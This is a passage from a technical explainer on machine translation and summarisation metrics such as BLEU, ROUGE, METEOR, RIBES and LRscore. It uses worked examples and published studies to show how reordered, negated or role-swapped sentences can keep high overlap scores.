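Summaries vary even more, because people also choose different content. *References Matter* (2025) scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same document and found an average ROUGE-L of only 25 to 29 out of 100 on three data sets.

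### Adding references

An extra reference helps if it shares the candidate's wording. Suppose we add this reference for the bridge sentence: "on friday the engineer declared the bridge fit for heavy lorries , and it will open again from midday ." The paraphrase now matches on 16 of 22 unigrams, 11 of 21 bigrams, 7 of 20 trigrams and 4 of 19 four-grams, and its BLEU rises from 0 to 0.409. If the extra reference is instead "on friday the engineer confirmed that heavy trucks can safely cross this bridge , which reopens at noon .", BLEU stays at 0 because the paraphrase still has no matching trigram.

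Language models make it easy to generate more references, which gives a faithful paraphrase more chances to match one. In *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023), scoring against many machine-generated references instead of one raised the BLEU of translations by Claude, then a new language model, from 22 to 50. The score of a translation system deliberately trained on the test set rose from 36 to 53, but its lead over the same kind of system without that training shrank from 8.8 points to 0.3, because having seen the exact wording of one reference hardly matters when there are many.

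Adding paraphrased references is useful only if the higher scores rank translations better, and the evidence on this is divided. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) reports that references diversified by a language model brought BLEU and other metrics closer to human ratings, and attributes the problem more to test sets with too few references than to the metrics. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that five automatic paraphrases per reference raised BLEU's system-level correlation with human ratings by only about 0.02 on average, and that using ten or twenty gave no further improvement.

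In a test with human paraphrases, two native English speakers wrote five versions of each of 500 references, making them as different from one another as they could. On single sentences, the extra references corrected 8.3% of BLEU's choices between two translations but spoiled 6.5%, because bad translations can match the added n-grams as well as good ones can. Callison-Burch and colleagues had similarly objected that a candidate can contain both "carry" and "take" for one source word and get credit for each from a different reference. The paraphrases in this test were more varied than any automatic ones, so better paraphrasing software alone would probably not remove the problem.

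For summaries, the benefit of extra references is more consistent system rankings. In *References Matter*, BLEU and ROUGE often ranked systems differently when a different person's summary was the only reference. On the news data set, the version of ROUGE that takes the best match among several references needed five to ten of them to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one. METEOR was fairly consistent even with one reference.

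### Matching stems and synonyms

METEOR is designed to recognise rewordings using a dictionary. In the bridge paraphrase, its first pass matches the seven identical tokens, which form four chunks ("on friday", "the engineer", "for heavy" and the full stop). Precision is 7/22 and recall is 7/20, so the Fmean is 0.347. The penalty is 0.5 × (4/7)³ = 0.093, so the score is 0.347 × (1 − 0.093) = 0.314.

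The stem pass adds no matches. The synonym pass matches "midday" with "noon", which are synonyms in WordNet. WordNet lists "lorry" as a kind of truck, not a synonym, so METEOR finds only eight matches. The last two rows below show what a dictionary that counts more words as synonyms would add.

| Pairs allowed | Matched tokens | Chunks | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical tokens only | 7 | 4 | 0.314 |
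| also "midday" and "noon" | 8 | 4 | 0.371 |
| also "lorries" and "trucks" | 9 | 4 | 0.426 |
| also "declared" and "said", "crossing" and "bridge", "fit" and "safe" | 12 | 5 | 0.573 |

Even with the most permissive dictionary, ten of the candidate's 22 tokens have no match. "Which may use it again from" corresponds to "and will be reopened at" only as a whole phrase, so matching single words cannot capture the equivalence. Yet the version in which the bridge is "unsafe" has a METEOR score of 0.949.

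A larger dictionary also produces false matches. METEOR accepts any two words that share a WordNet entry, whatever they mean in the sentence (Apidianaki and Marie, 2015, *METEOR-WSD*). "Bridge" and "span" share one, so "span" in "a span of years" could match "bridge" in "a bridge over a river".

Owczarzak, Groves and colleagues (2006), in *Contextual Bitext-Derived Paraphrases in Automatic MT Evaluation*, avoided general dictionaries for this reason. They aligned the French source sentences of a test set with the English references and treated English words as equivalent if they aligned with the same French word. For example, "question", "issue" and "matter" all aligned with French "question". Swapping these equivalents into the references, one at a time, raised a statistical system's BLEU from 0.213 to 0.241. On a sample of 100 sentences, the correlation with human ratings rose only from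 0.297 to 0.307. Add-one smoothing alone raised it to 0.396, so zero scores had been the bigger problem for single sentences.

### References written as paraphrases

Human translators tend to follow the source sentence phrase by phrase, which produces a style called translationese. A system that also translates phrase by phrase will share more n-grams with such a reference than one that writes more freely. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) therefore changed the existing German references instead of adding to them. They asked linguists to paraphrase the references as much as possible, with new sentence structures and as many synonyms as they could find.

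BLEU scores fell sharply when the reference translations were paraphrased. The system that human raters placed first in the 2019 English-to-German competition dropped from 43.6 to 15.1. Yet BLEU's ranking of the 22 systems moved closer to the human ranking, with Kendall's tau rising from 0.72 to 0.79. Using two ordinary translations as references gave a tau of 0.75, no better than using the second one alone.

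The matching four-grams suggest why. The top system's most frequent matches with the ordinary reference were stock phrases, such as the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. Its most frequent matches with the paraphrase were content phrases, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". The linguists had reworded everything they could, so the remaining matches were mostly phrases that a correct translation can hardly avoid.

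The method also corrected the order of three systems that BLEU had misranked with ordinary references because the better systems produced more natural German. The margins were thin, however, with BLEU scores against the paraphrases of 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9 for systems that humans rated 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8.

A paraphrased reference lowers every system's score, which removes an unfair advantage when someone compares systems, but it doesn't make a faithful rewording score high. For a single sentence, it can make matters worse. If the bridge paraphrase becomes the reference and the original sentence becomes the candidate, unsmoothed BLEU is again 0 and ROUGE-1 is 0.333. Because the reference has "fit", the word "safe" matches nothing, and changing it to "unsafe" leaves every BLEU and ROUGE score unchanged. Against the original reference, the same change did lower BLEU, from 1 to 0.858.

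## How can a scrambled sentence keep its score?

The bridge paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original and gets a BLEU of 0. The next candidate has exactly the same tokens as the original, cut into four blocks and put back in another order:

"heavy trucks and will be reopened at noon this bridge is safe for the engineer said on friday that ."

The scrambled text isn't a sentence, and its readable parts wrongly state that trucks will be reopened at noon and that the bridge is safe for the engineer. Against the original, it has a BLEU of 0.773, a ROUGE-1 of 1, a ROUGE-2 of 0.842, a ROUGE-L of 0.45 and a METEOR of 0.996. Only ROUGE-L drops by more than a quarter.

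### What each formula registers

The blocks are "heavy trucks … noon" (8 tokens), "this bridge is safe for" (5), "the engineer … that" (6) and the full stop. An n-gram fails to match only if it crosses one of the three joins between blocks.

| n | n-grams in the candidate | straddling a join | pₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 3: "noon this", "for the", "that ." | 16/19 = 0.842 |
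| 3 | 18 | 5 | 13/18 = 0.722 |
| 4 | 17 | 7 | 10/17 = 0.588 |

The product of the four n-gram precisions is 0.358, and its fourth root is 0.773. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty and the BLEU score is 0.773. A join in the middle of a sentence breaks one bigram, two trigrams and three four-grams, however far the blocks have moved.

ROUGE-1 stays at 1 because no word has changed, and ROUGE-2 is 16/19, as the table shows. All 20 tokens match in four chunks, so METEOR's penalty for broken order is only 0.5 × (4/20)³ = 0.004. Even with ten chunks, the score would be 0.94.

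ROUGE-L does better because the longest common subsequence is only the block about the trucks plus the full stop, 9 tokens out of 20. But it gives no credit for tokens outside that sequence, whether or not they are in good order. Reversing the scramble's 11 tokens between "noon" and the full stop, to read "that friday on said engineer the for safe is bridge this", leaves ROUGE-L at 0.45 but lowers BLEU to 0.436. Lin admitted this weakness in *ROUGE* with a smaller example. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidate "the gunman police killed" gets credit for "the gunman" or "police killed", but not both.

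### Counting the orderings

Callison-Burch and colleagues worked out how many scrambles of a given candidate BLEU tolerates. The argument is short:

1. Mark every place in the candidate where two neighbouring tokens form a bigram that no reference contains.
2. A longer n-gram that crosses a mark includes that bigram, so it can't match either. Every matching n-gram therefore lies inside one of the blocks between marks.
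3. Moving the blocks around leaves all those matches intact. The number of n-grams in the candidate and its length stay the same too, so BLEU can't fall. It can rise, if two blocks happen to meet in a way that some reference contains.
4. A candidate of k tokens has k − 1 bigrams. If b of them match, there are k − 1 − b marks and k − b blocks, which one can arrange in (k − b)! ways.

For the scrambled bridge sentence, k is 20 and b is 16, so there are 4! = 24 arrangements. Eleven of them restore none of the broken bigrams and score exactly 0.773. The other 13, including the original sentence, score higher.

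Their example is a machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami, which has 18 tokens and 10 matching bigrams. Splitting it wherever a bigram doesn't match gives eight blocks: "appeared calm", "when", "he was", "taken", "to the American plane", ",", "which will" and "to Miami , Florida ." These can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways, all with a BLEU at least as high as the original translation's 0.42. One arrangement begins "which will he was , when taken appeared calm". The same calculation on a set of translations from the system that came second on BLEU in a 2005 evaluation gave more than 10^73 arrangements for some sentences. That takes at least 55 blocks, so those sentences must have been very long and matched the references poorly.

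The argument also applies to ROUGE-2, which counts the same bigrams, and to METEOR, whose penalty depends on the number of chunks, not their positions. For ROUGE-1, every word is its own block, so all 20! orderings of the bridge sentence (about 2.4 × 10^18) get the maximum score. The argument does not apply to ROUGE-L.

### Borrowing from several references

When there are several references, a candidate's words can be replaced without changing its score. BLEU doesn't check that neighbouring matches come from the same reference or make sense together. Callison-Burch and colleagues built a sentence with the same match counts as the prisoner sentence, drawing the matches from its four references. The result starts "was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him", continues with "seemed quite", and ends with two words that match nothing, "when" and "taken". As printed, it is one token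 shorter than the original translation, which raises the precisions slightly and adds a small brevity penalty. The two effects cancel almost exactly, and the BLEU score is again 0.42.

The unmatched words can also be replaced with other unmatched words without changing the score, because BLEU registers only that they failed to match. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "black" and "helicopters" would do just as well as "when" and "taken". For the same reason, replacing "secure" with "unsafe" did not lower the score.

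They also noted that the number of possible arrangements shrinks as a translation approaches a reference, because more bigrams match and fewer blocks remain. The bridge sentence with "not" added has 21 tokens and 18 matching bigrams, which leaves 3 blocks and 6 arrangements. A perfect copy has only one arrangement. But closeness to the reference isn't the same as quality, since the faithful bridge paraphrase has 22 tokens and only 3 matching bigrams. That leaves 19 blocks and 19! arrangements (about 1.2 × 10^17) that would do no worse on ROUGE-2 than the paraphrase.

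A count of possible scrambles also doesn't show that any system produces them, and Callison-Burch and colleagues called it a theoretical point. In practice, it matters which kinds of disorder appear in real output, because some lower the scores much more than others.

### Shuffled words, moved blocks and swapped roles

If someone shuffles the bridge sentence word by word, BLEU notices at once. Here is one such shuffle:

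"noon the safe will on heavy . engineer be this for friday reopened said trucks is at that and bridge"

No bigram of the original survives, so ROUGE-2 and BLEU are 0. This is typical, since a random order of 20 different tokens keeps about one original bigram on average and keeps a four-gram in roughly one shuffle out of 400. ROUGE-1 is still 1, and METEOR, with 20 chunks, applies its full penalty and gives 0.5. Longer n-grams therefore detect complete shuffles well. In tests on Indian languages, *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that shuffling lowered ROUGE's translation scores more than any other alteration did.

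Moving whole blocks of text is the opposite case, and the larger the blocks, the less the scores change. Suppose a set of instructions has ten steps of ten tokens each. Any reordering of the steps keeps at least 90 of the 99 bigrams, 80 of the 98 trigrams and 70 of the 97 four-grams, so BLEU stays at 0.855 or above, even if the last step now tells the reader to cut the cloth. *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* (2025) reordered the steps of 22 generated sewing instructions because this produces texts that look like the correct ones but that nobody could follow. In that paper, neither BLEU nor BERTScore correlated significantly with the number of errors in the generated instructions.

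Swapping the subject and object of a sentence can mean moving only two words. Bigram overlap detects the swap in a three-word headline, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" share no bigram. It misses the swap in a four-word example from Lin. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L separates them, giving the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

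That separation weakens as the sentence grows, for the same reason that "not" costs less in a longer text. Take this reference, which has 20 tokens like the bridge sentence:

"on friday the engineer accused the mayor of hiding cracks in this bridge from drivers who use it daily ."

If the engineer and the mayor swap places, the mayor accuses the engineer. ROUGE-1 is 1, and ROUGE-L is 0.90 because 18 of the 20 tokens remain in order. METEOR is 0.992. ROUGE-2 is 0.895, because "the mayor" and "the engineer" are both bigrams in the reference and only "mayor accused" and "engineer of" are new. BLEU falls the most, to 0.770, about the same as for the block scramble. But this candidate is more dangerous than the block scramble, because it is fluent English that makes a false accusation, while the scramble is visibly broken.

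Real systems made such errors. Isozaki, Hirao and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Translation Quality for Distant Language Pairs*, report that the best-known online statistical translator of the time turned the Japanese for "Mary killed John" into "John killed Mary". Japanese puts the verb last, and it puts a cause before the word for "because". Systems that translated phrase by phrase tended to keep the Japanese order, so they swapped causes and effects. Where the reference was "he was interested in world history because he read the book", a typical output was "he read the book because he was interested in world history". This output keeps all 11 words, 9 of 10 bigrams, 6 of 9 trigrams and 4 of 8 four-grams, so its BLEU is 0.740.

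### RIBES: counting pairs of words

To catch such errors, Isozaki and colleagues compared the order of all the words in the two sentences, near and far. Their method works in three steps. It pairs off the words that occur exactly once in each sentence, and uses neighbouring words to pair those that occur more than once (here "he", by means of "he was" and "he read"). It then writes down, for each paired word of the candidate in turn, its position in the reference. For the world history example that gives

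8, 9, 10, 11, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6

Finally, it counts the pairs of numbers that are in rising order. There are 6 such pairs among the first four numbers and 15 among the last six, which makes 21 of the 55 possible pairs, or 0.382. This is Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement between rankings used above for metrics and radiologists, applied to word positions and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Used alone, this share would overrate a candidate that had only two words in common with its reference, as long as they came in the right order. The published score, RIBES, therefore has two more factors. Isozaki and Kouchi (2015), in *Dependency Analysis of Scrambled References for Better Evaluation of Japanese Translations*, give it as

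RIBES = (share of pairs in order) × P^0.25 × BP^0.10

where P is single-word precision and BP is BLEU's brevity penalty. The small exponents keep either factor from dominating. Isozaki and Kouchi illustrate the gain with the reference "he caught a cold because he got soaked in the rain". The version with cause and effect swapped has a BLEU of 0.74 and a RIBES of 0.38. A correct translation with other words, "he caught a cold because he had gotten wet in the rain", has a BLEU of only 0.53 and a RIBES above 0.9.

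Lin's package already included a score based on the same principle, ROUGE-S, which counts skip-bigrams, or pairs of words in sentence order with any gap between them. In Lin's example, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.5 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.167. The block scramble keeps 72 of the 190 word pairs in order, so ROUGE-S and RIBES both give it 0.379.

Isozaki and colleagues checked their measure on translations of Japanese patents into English by 15 systems. Three judges had rated 100 sentences for how much of the meaning came through. Ranking the systems by BLEU agreed only moderately with ranking them by these ratings (a rank correlation of 0.515, where 1 is perfect agreement), and METEOR did no better (0.490). Versions of the pair-counting score reached 0.94. So, nearly, did ROUGE-L, at 0.903, which fits its being the only older score to take the block scramble seriously. Later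 rounds of the same patent evaluation repeated the pattern:

| Patent translation round | Direction | BLEU | RIBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTCIR-9 | Japanese to English | 0.042 | 0.632 |
| NTCIR-9 | English to Japanese | 0.029 | 0.716 |
| NTCIR-10 | Japanese to English | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| NTCIR-10 | English to Japanese | 0.36 | 0.79 |

The advantage of the pair-counting scores mostly disappeared on translations between European languages. For German parliamentary texts, BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.821 with human rankings, and the pair-counting scores had at most 0.714. For French ones, BLEU had 0.679 and the pair-counting scores at most 0.857. Systems make few long-range mistakes when the two languages have similar word order, so a word-order score has little to detect.

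### LRscore: order mixed with overlap

At about the same time, Birch and Osborne (2010), in *LRscore for Evaluating Lexical and Reordering Quality in MT*, proposed adding an order measure to BLEU instead of replacing it:

LRscore = α × R + (1 − α) × BLEU

R measures agreement in word order and includes a brevity penalty, and α sets its weight. One version of R compares the order of all pairs of words, as RIBES does. Another counts the words in exactly the right position.

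Their follow-up paper, *Reordering Metrics for MT* (Birch and Osborne, 2011), shows what R adds using two altered copies of a ten-word sentence, one with the fifth and sixth words swapped and the other with its two halves swapped.

| Score (out of 100) | Two neighbours swapped | Halves swapped |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, smoothed | 61.8 | 81.3 |
| METEOR | 86.9 | 92.6 |
| Order of word pairs | 85.1 | 25.5 |

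BLEU and METEOR scores are higher for the copy with its halves swapped than for the copy with two neighbouring words swapped, because the first has one join and the second has three. The pair-based R is higher for the copy with the neighbours swapped. R is 1 minus the square root of the share of word pairs that are out of order, and that share is 1 in 45 for the swapped neighbours and 25 in 45 for the swapped halves.

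Whether readers would agree with R depends on the sentence. Birch and Osborne assume that people mind how many words are out of place, which is plausible for the cause-and-effect errors. But the bridge sentence can also be turned round like this:

"this bridge is safe for heavy trucks and will be reopened at noon , the engineer said on friday ."

Moving five words from one end of a sentence to the other can leave it correct, while swapping the neighbouring words "is" and "safe" can produce a clear error. BLEU ignores how far words move, partly by design, to allow for harmless reorderings. A score that measures distance has to give up some of that tolerance.

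The next table compares RIBES with the older scores. The role-swap row uses the sentence about the engineer and the mayor, scored against its own reference. The other rows use versions of the bridge sentence.

| Candidate | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | RIBES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocks scrambled | 0.773 | 0.996 | 0.45 | 0.379 |
| words shuffled at random | 0 | 0.500 | 0.30 | 0.505 |
| clause moved, meaning kept | 0.814 | 0.948 | 0.70 | 0.612 |
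| roles swapped | 0.770 | 0.992 | 0.90 | 0.958 |
| "is not safe" | 0.866 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

METEOR ranks the block scramble above the correct sentence with the moved clause, because the comma and the missing "that" lower the correct sentence's score more than the disorder lowers the scramble's. RIBES ranks those two correctly, but it puts the random shuffle above the block scramble, a mistake BLEU doesn't make. About half of all word pairs in a random order are in sequence by chance, so pair counting gives a random shuffle a score of around 0.5.

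This is a good reason to mix the two kinds of score, as LRscore does. For Chinese-to-English translation, Birch and Osborne gave R a weight of about 26% in the version that combines the pair-based R with smoothed BLEU. With those weights, the block scramble gets 0.636 and the random shuffle 0.159. R gets more weight for language pairs where the translation has to rearrange the source sentence more.

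On average, LRscore agrees with human judges only slightly more often than METEOR and BLEU do. Birch and Osborne tested the metrics against 52,265 human judgements about which of two translations was better. Averaged over eight European language pairs, the best version of LRscore chose the same translation as the judge in 58.7% of cases, compared with 57.5% for METEOR and 57.1% for BLEU. For German into English, where word order changes most, LRscore agreed with the judge in 61.0% of cases and BLEU in 58.7%. METEOR did better than LRscore on the two Czech pairs, which need the least reordering.

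They also tuned a Chinese-to-English system to maximise LRscore and compared it with the same system tuned on BLEU. Both versions had a BLEU score of about 31. Human judges preferred the LRscore output 189 times and the BLEU output 158 times, with 13 undecided, and the paper gives a probability of 0.048 that a lead this large would arise by chance. This is weak evidence, because the 360 judgements cover only 120 sentences, judged three times each, and judgements of the same sentence aren't independent. But it suggests that readers could see differences in word order that BLEU didn't measure.

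### Languages with free word order

The problem with scoring word order strictly is clearest in Japanese. "John bought a PC in Tokyo" is "John-ga Tokyo-de PC-wo katta", where small endings mark the subject, the place and the object. The verb has to come last, but the other three phrases can go in any of six orders. Isozaki and Kouchi note that "PC-wo Tokyo-de John-ga katta" is perfectly good for most Japanese speakers but has a RIBES score of 0.43. That is only a little higher than the score of the scrambled bridge sentence.

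To fix this, they generated the permissible orders and used them all as references. A program finds which words depend on which, then lists every order that keeps each word before the one it depends on. Accepting all of these made RIBES agree less well with human ratings of the systems, because some new orders changed the meaning. In a sentence about a phone call from Alice after John bought a PC, moving "from Alice" to the front makes it sound as if Alice sold the PC. They therefore analysed each new sentence again and kept it only if the words still depended on one another in the same way. This gave alternative orders for about 85% of the references, improved agreement with human ratings of single sentences, and left the ranking of systems about as good as before.

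### Checking who did what

Neither RIBES nor any of the overlap scores helps much with swapped roles. The sentence that falsely accuses the engineer has a RIBES score of 0.958, since only 8 of its 190 word pairs are out of order. The error is in the relation between "accused" and its two nouns, which can hardly be judged from how far the nouns moved.

Some evaluations therefore directly compare who did what to whom. A program breaks each sentence into a verb and its participants, here an accuser and an accused, and the score is the F1 of the relations that both texts share. *EEGHyena2* (2026), on turning brain recordings into text, reports such a "role-F1" next to BLEU and ROUGE because a text can share many words with its reference but have them in a different order. When the engineer and the mayor trade places, both participants of "accused" are wrong, so the relation score drops. *A Dynamic,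 Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation* (2022) includes a test category for switched roles. The starting hypothesis was that metrics that compare graphs of a sentence's meaning would detect these switches better than text-based metrics, with the possible exception of BERTScore.

Relation scores depend on the accuracy of the program that finds the relations. The analyser that Isozaki and Kouchi used in 2015 got fewer than 60% of the Japanese reference sentences completely right, even though people had written them. Garbled output is harder to analyse, so relation scores may be least reliable on the texts that most need checking.

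## What do controlled tests on altered sentences show?

The bridge sentence is a single invented example, but several groups have run the same kind of experiment on thousands of others. They change a text in one known way and compare its scores before and after. In one study, BLEU falls for at least 97.5% of negated sentences. In another, it still averages above 0.8 after a program has negated the sentences of 2,000 news articles. These results are compatible, because the first counts how often the score falls and the second measures how high it remains.

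### Captions with up to 20 references

*MUTT* (Boag, Campos and colleagues, 2016) tested metrics the way programmers test software, with small checks that each covered one behaviour. It took English sentence pairs from SICK, a data set built from descriptions of photographs and short videos. Simple rules found the pairs that differ in a single respect, such as "A jet is flying" and "A jet is not flying". SICK contains no ungrammatical sentences, so a program generated those. Many people had described each photograph or video, and Boag and colleagues scored the sentences against 5, 10 and 20 of these reference descriptions.

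The rule for success depended on the type of edit. If an edit changed the meaning or broke the grammar, the original had to score higher than the edited sentence. If an edit kept the meaning, the edited sentence's score had to be within 15% of the original's. The table gives the percentage of pairs that met the rule.

| Edit | Pairs | Rule | BLEU, 5 references | BLEU, 20 references | METEOR, 5 references | METEOR, 20 references |
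|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man is" becomes "There is no man" | 337 | original higher | 99.1 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| "not" added to the verb | 202 | original higher | 97.5 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| antonym ("short hair", "long hair") | 246 | original higher | 76.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| phrases reordered ("Is slicing garlics a woman") | 500 | original higher | 83.0 | 94.2 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
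| active to passive | 238 | within 15% | 7.6 | 3.8 | 23.9 | 13.0 |
| synonymous phrase | 240 | within 15% | 45.0 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| "a" becomes "the", or the reverse | 65 | within 15% | 21.5 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 70.8 |

BLEU looks nearly perfect on negation and nearly useless on passives because its score falls when the wording moves away from the references. The ordering rule used for negation counts any fall as a success, however small, while the 15% rule used for passives counts any fall that isn't small as a failure. A formula that only counted changed words would also do well under the ordering rule and badly under the 15% rule.

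Sentence length also matters, because changing one word lowers BLEU more in a short text than in a long one. Captions are short, so even a small edit can easily move BLEU by more than 15%. The same 15% rule would give the wrong answer for both versions of the bridge sentence. "This bridge is not safe" scores 0.866 against the original's 1, so the rule would count it as having the same meaning, but it would reject the harmless version with "the engineer said on friday" moved to the end, which scores 0.814.

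Boag and colleagues applied both the ordering test and the size test to negation only for their own toy metric, which averages a sentence's word vectors and ignores word order. When the edit added "not", the metric scored the original higher in 61% to 75% of pairs, depending on the number of references, so it passed the ordering test most of the time. But the two scores were within 15% of each other in every pair, so it always failed the size test.

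The toy metric did much better on the pairs with "There is no man", ranking about 98% of them correctly. Boag and colleagues traced this to the data, where that edit replaces about three times as many words as adding "not" does. Some of BLEU's success in the first row of the table must have the same cause.

### Why more references hurt the passives

In MUTT, BLEU's success rate on passives fell from 7.6% with 5 references to 4.6% with 10 and 3.8% with 20. Boag and colleagues explain that people mostly describe pictures in the active voice, so nearly every added reference favours the active sentence.

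A small example shows the mechanism. The active caption is "a man is cutting a potato", the passive is "a potato is being cut by a man", and the only reference is "a man is slicing a potato". Neither caption shares a four-word run with the reference, so both have an unsmoothed BLEU of 0. Now add a second reference, "a man is cutting a vegetable":

| Caption | Single words | Pairs | Three-word runs | Four-word runs | BLEU |
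|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active, one reference | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0 |
| active, two references | 6/6 | 5/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.841 |
| passive, one reference | 5/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |
| passive, two references | 5/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

The new reference raises the active caption's score to 0.841 but leaves the passive caption's at 0. This turns a success into a failure under the 15% rule, because the two earlier scores of 0 were equal and counted as a match. Some of BLEU's few successes with five references may have been ties at 0.

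The figure for swapping "a" and "the" rose instead, from 21.5% to 53.8%, because a larger set of captions has both words in the same positions. Extra references therefore help with variations that people often write and hurt with those they rarely write, whether or not the variation is correct.

The ordering results for antonyms also improved with more reference captions. Replacing "short" with "long" lowers the score only if "short" matched a word in one of the captions, and a match is more likely when there are more captions.

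### Translations with one planted error

DEMETR is a harder ordering test than MUTT because its undamaged texts are machine translations, each with only one reference. Karpinska and colleagues sampled 100 sentences from each of ten languages, including French and Japanese, choosing only those with references of 15 to 25 words. They translated the sentences into English with Google Translate in May 2022 and edited or replaced any translation with a critical error.

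Then they introduced one error at a time, of 35 kinds, using hand-written rules, suggestions from the language model GPT-3, or freelancers. They checked the results by hand, which gave about 31,000 examples. Each kind of error is classed as minor if a reader can still recover the meaning, major if details go missing, and critical if crucial information is lost or wrong.

BLEU was higher for the undamaged translation in 78.7% of cases, METEOR in 73.6% and ROUGE-2 in 66.6%. These averages give a misleading ranking, because they include errors of typography. The ROUGE-2 program ignored capital letters and punctuation, so the score stayed the same when someone removed the final full stop or put the whole sentence in lower case. A tie counts as a failure, which gave ROUGE-2 a success rate of 0% on both. On critical errors alone the three scores are much closer, and METEOR comes first:

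| Severity of the planted error | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| minor | 72.5 | 59.0 | 47.1 |
| major | 83.4 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
| critical | 80.3 | 83.0 | 76.9 |

BLEU is thus slightly less reliable on critical errors than on major ones. The individual kinds of error show why:

| Planted error | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all words shuffled | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| word added that changes the meaning | 93.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
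| statement negated, or the reverse | 91.3 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| name replaced by another name | 90.5 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| number replaced by another number | 89.0 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| one word left untranslated | 73.1 | 72.5 | 68.4 |
| word replaced by a too general one | 69.5 | 66.3 | 63.3 |
| word replaced by its antonym | 65.4 | 68.9 | 57.7 |

Success rates are among the highest for additions and negations because an extra word nearly always adds unmatched n-grams, whatever the rest of the translation contains. A replacement, like "plumber" for "inspector" in the earlier example, does not change the score if the original word was already unmatched. The success rate on replacements is therefore roughly the share of cases in which the original word matched the reference.

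That explains the order of the lower rows. A correct translation has to reproduce names and numbers, so they usually match, and replacing them usually lowers the score. Ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives have alternatives, so they match less often. The same explanation fits the three figures for antonyms. METEOR also counts stems and synonyms as matches, so an antonym is more likely to remove a match (68.9%). BLEU counts only identical words (65.4%), and ROUGE-2 counts an identical word only when it is next to another matching word (57.7%).

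Replacing "pain" with "pleasure", one of DEMETR's own examples, is at least as harmful as getting a name wrong. BLEU catches wrong names more often than antonyms only because translators have less choice in how to translate a name. This suggests that BLEU would catch errors less often in a system that words its translations more freely than Google Translate did in 2022, because fewer of its words would match a reference even before the errors were added.

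BLEU missed 8.7% of the negations, more than twice as many as ROUGE-2. One cause may be the brevity penalty, which becomes milder when a word is added to a translation shorter than its reference. If "not" lands in a stretch where nothing matches, this gain can exceed the loss in precision. For example, adding a word in such a stretch of an 18-token translation with a 22-token reference lowers the four precisions by about 6% on average and raises the penalty factor by slightly more, so BLEU rises by half a percent. ROUGE-2 has no brevity penalty, so the extra word can only lower it.

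DEMETR and MUTT report different results on word order because they change it in different ways. DEMETR shuffles every word, which leaves almost no matching runs of words, so all three scores pass almost every time. MUTT moves whole phrases, and pass rates range from 81% to 94%. Boag and colleagues attribute METEOR's slightly weaker results to its chunk counting, since the reordered caption has the same chunks as the original.

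### How far do the scores fall?

Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, measured how far scores dropped, which the ordering test does not measure. They took 2,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, damaged them to increasing degrees and scored each damaged text against its original. An undamaged text would score 1.

Swapping more random pairs of words or deleting more words steadily lowered BLEU to almost zero. Repeating the end of the text over and over lowered it to about 0.2. Negation, which reversed every claim in the text, left BLEU's average between 0.81 and 0.86, in line with the 0.866 for the bridge sentence.

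Their program negates sentences more crudely than an editor would, though. It negates the main verb, which in the bridge sentence is "said", so it would produce something like "the engineer did not say on friday that this bridge is safe". This sentence has a BLEU of 0.788, lower than the version with "is not safe", but it does not mean that the bridge is dangerous. Koch and colleagues point out that the program may negate only part of a long news sentence. They also had no human ratings, so the experiment shows that BLEU falls little after negation but not how far it should fall.

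*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* supplies that missing half. It covers six tasks, including translation, summarisation and image captioning, with 34 templates for editing a text and 25 metrics. The 15 annotators rated each template, not each edited sentence. Their penalties were fairly consistent, with a standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average penalties from two random halves of the group agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.79. The deviation for an edit is then

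(change in the human rating) − (change in the metric's score)

A negative value means that the metric fell too little, and a positive one that it fell too much. The paper's own example sentences show how the overlap scores behave. The values below are computed from the formulas, with the unedited sentence as the reference:

| Edit | After the edit | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
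| negation | "It will not rain on Monday." | 0.489 | 0.923 | 0.965 |
| words jumbled | "We badminton every evening play." | 0 | 0.833 | 0.852 |
| synonym for "delicious" | "The mangoes are tasty." | 0 | 0.800 | 0.750 |

The METEOR value in the last row holds only if METEOR's dictionary does not pair "tasty" with "delicious"; if it does, the score is 0.996. Without that pairing, all three metrics score the synonym edit no higher than either of the other two edits, although it is the only one that should not lower the score.

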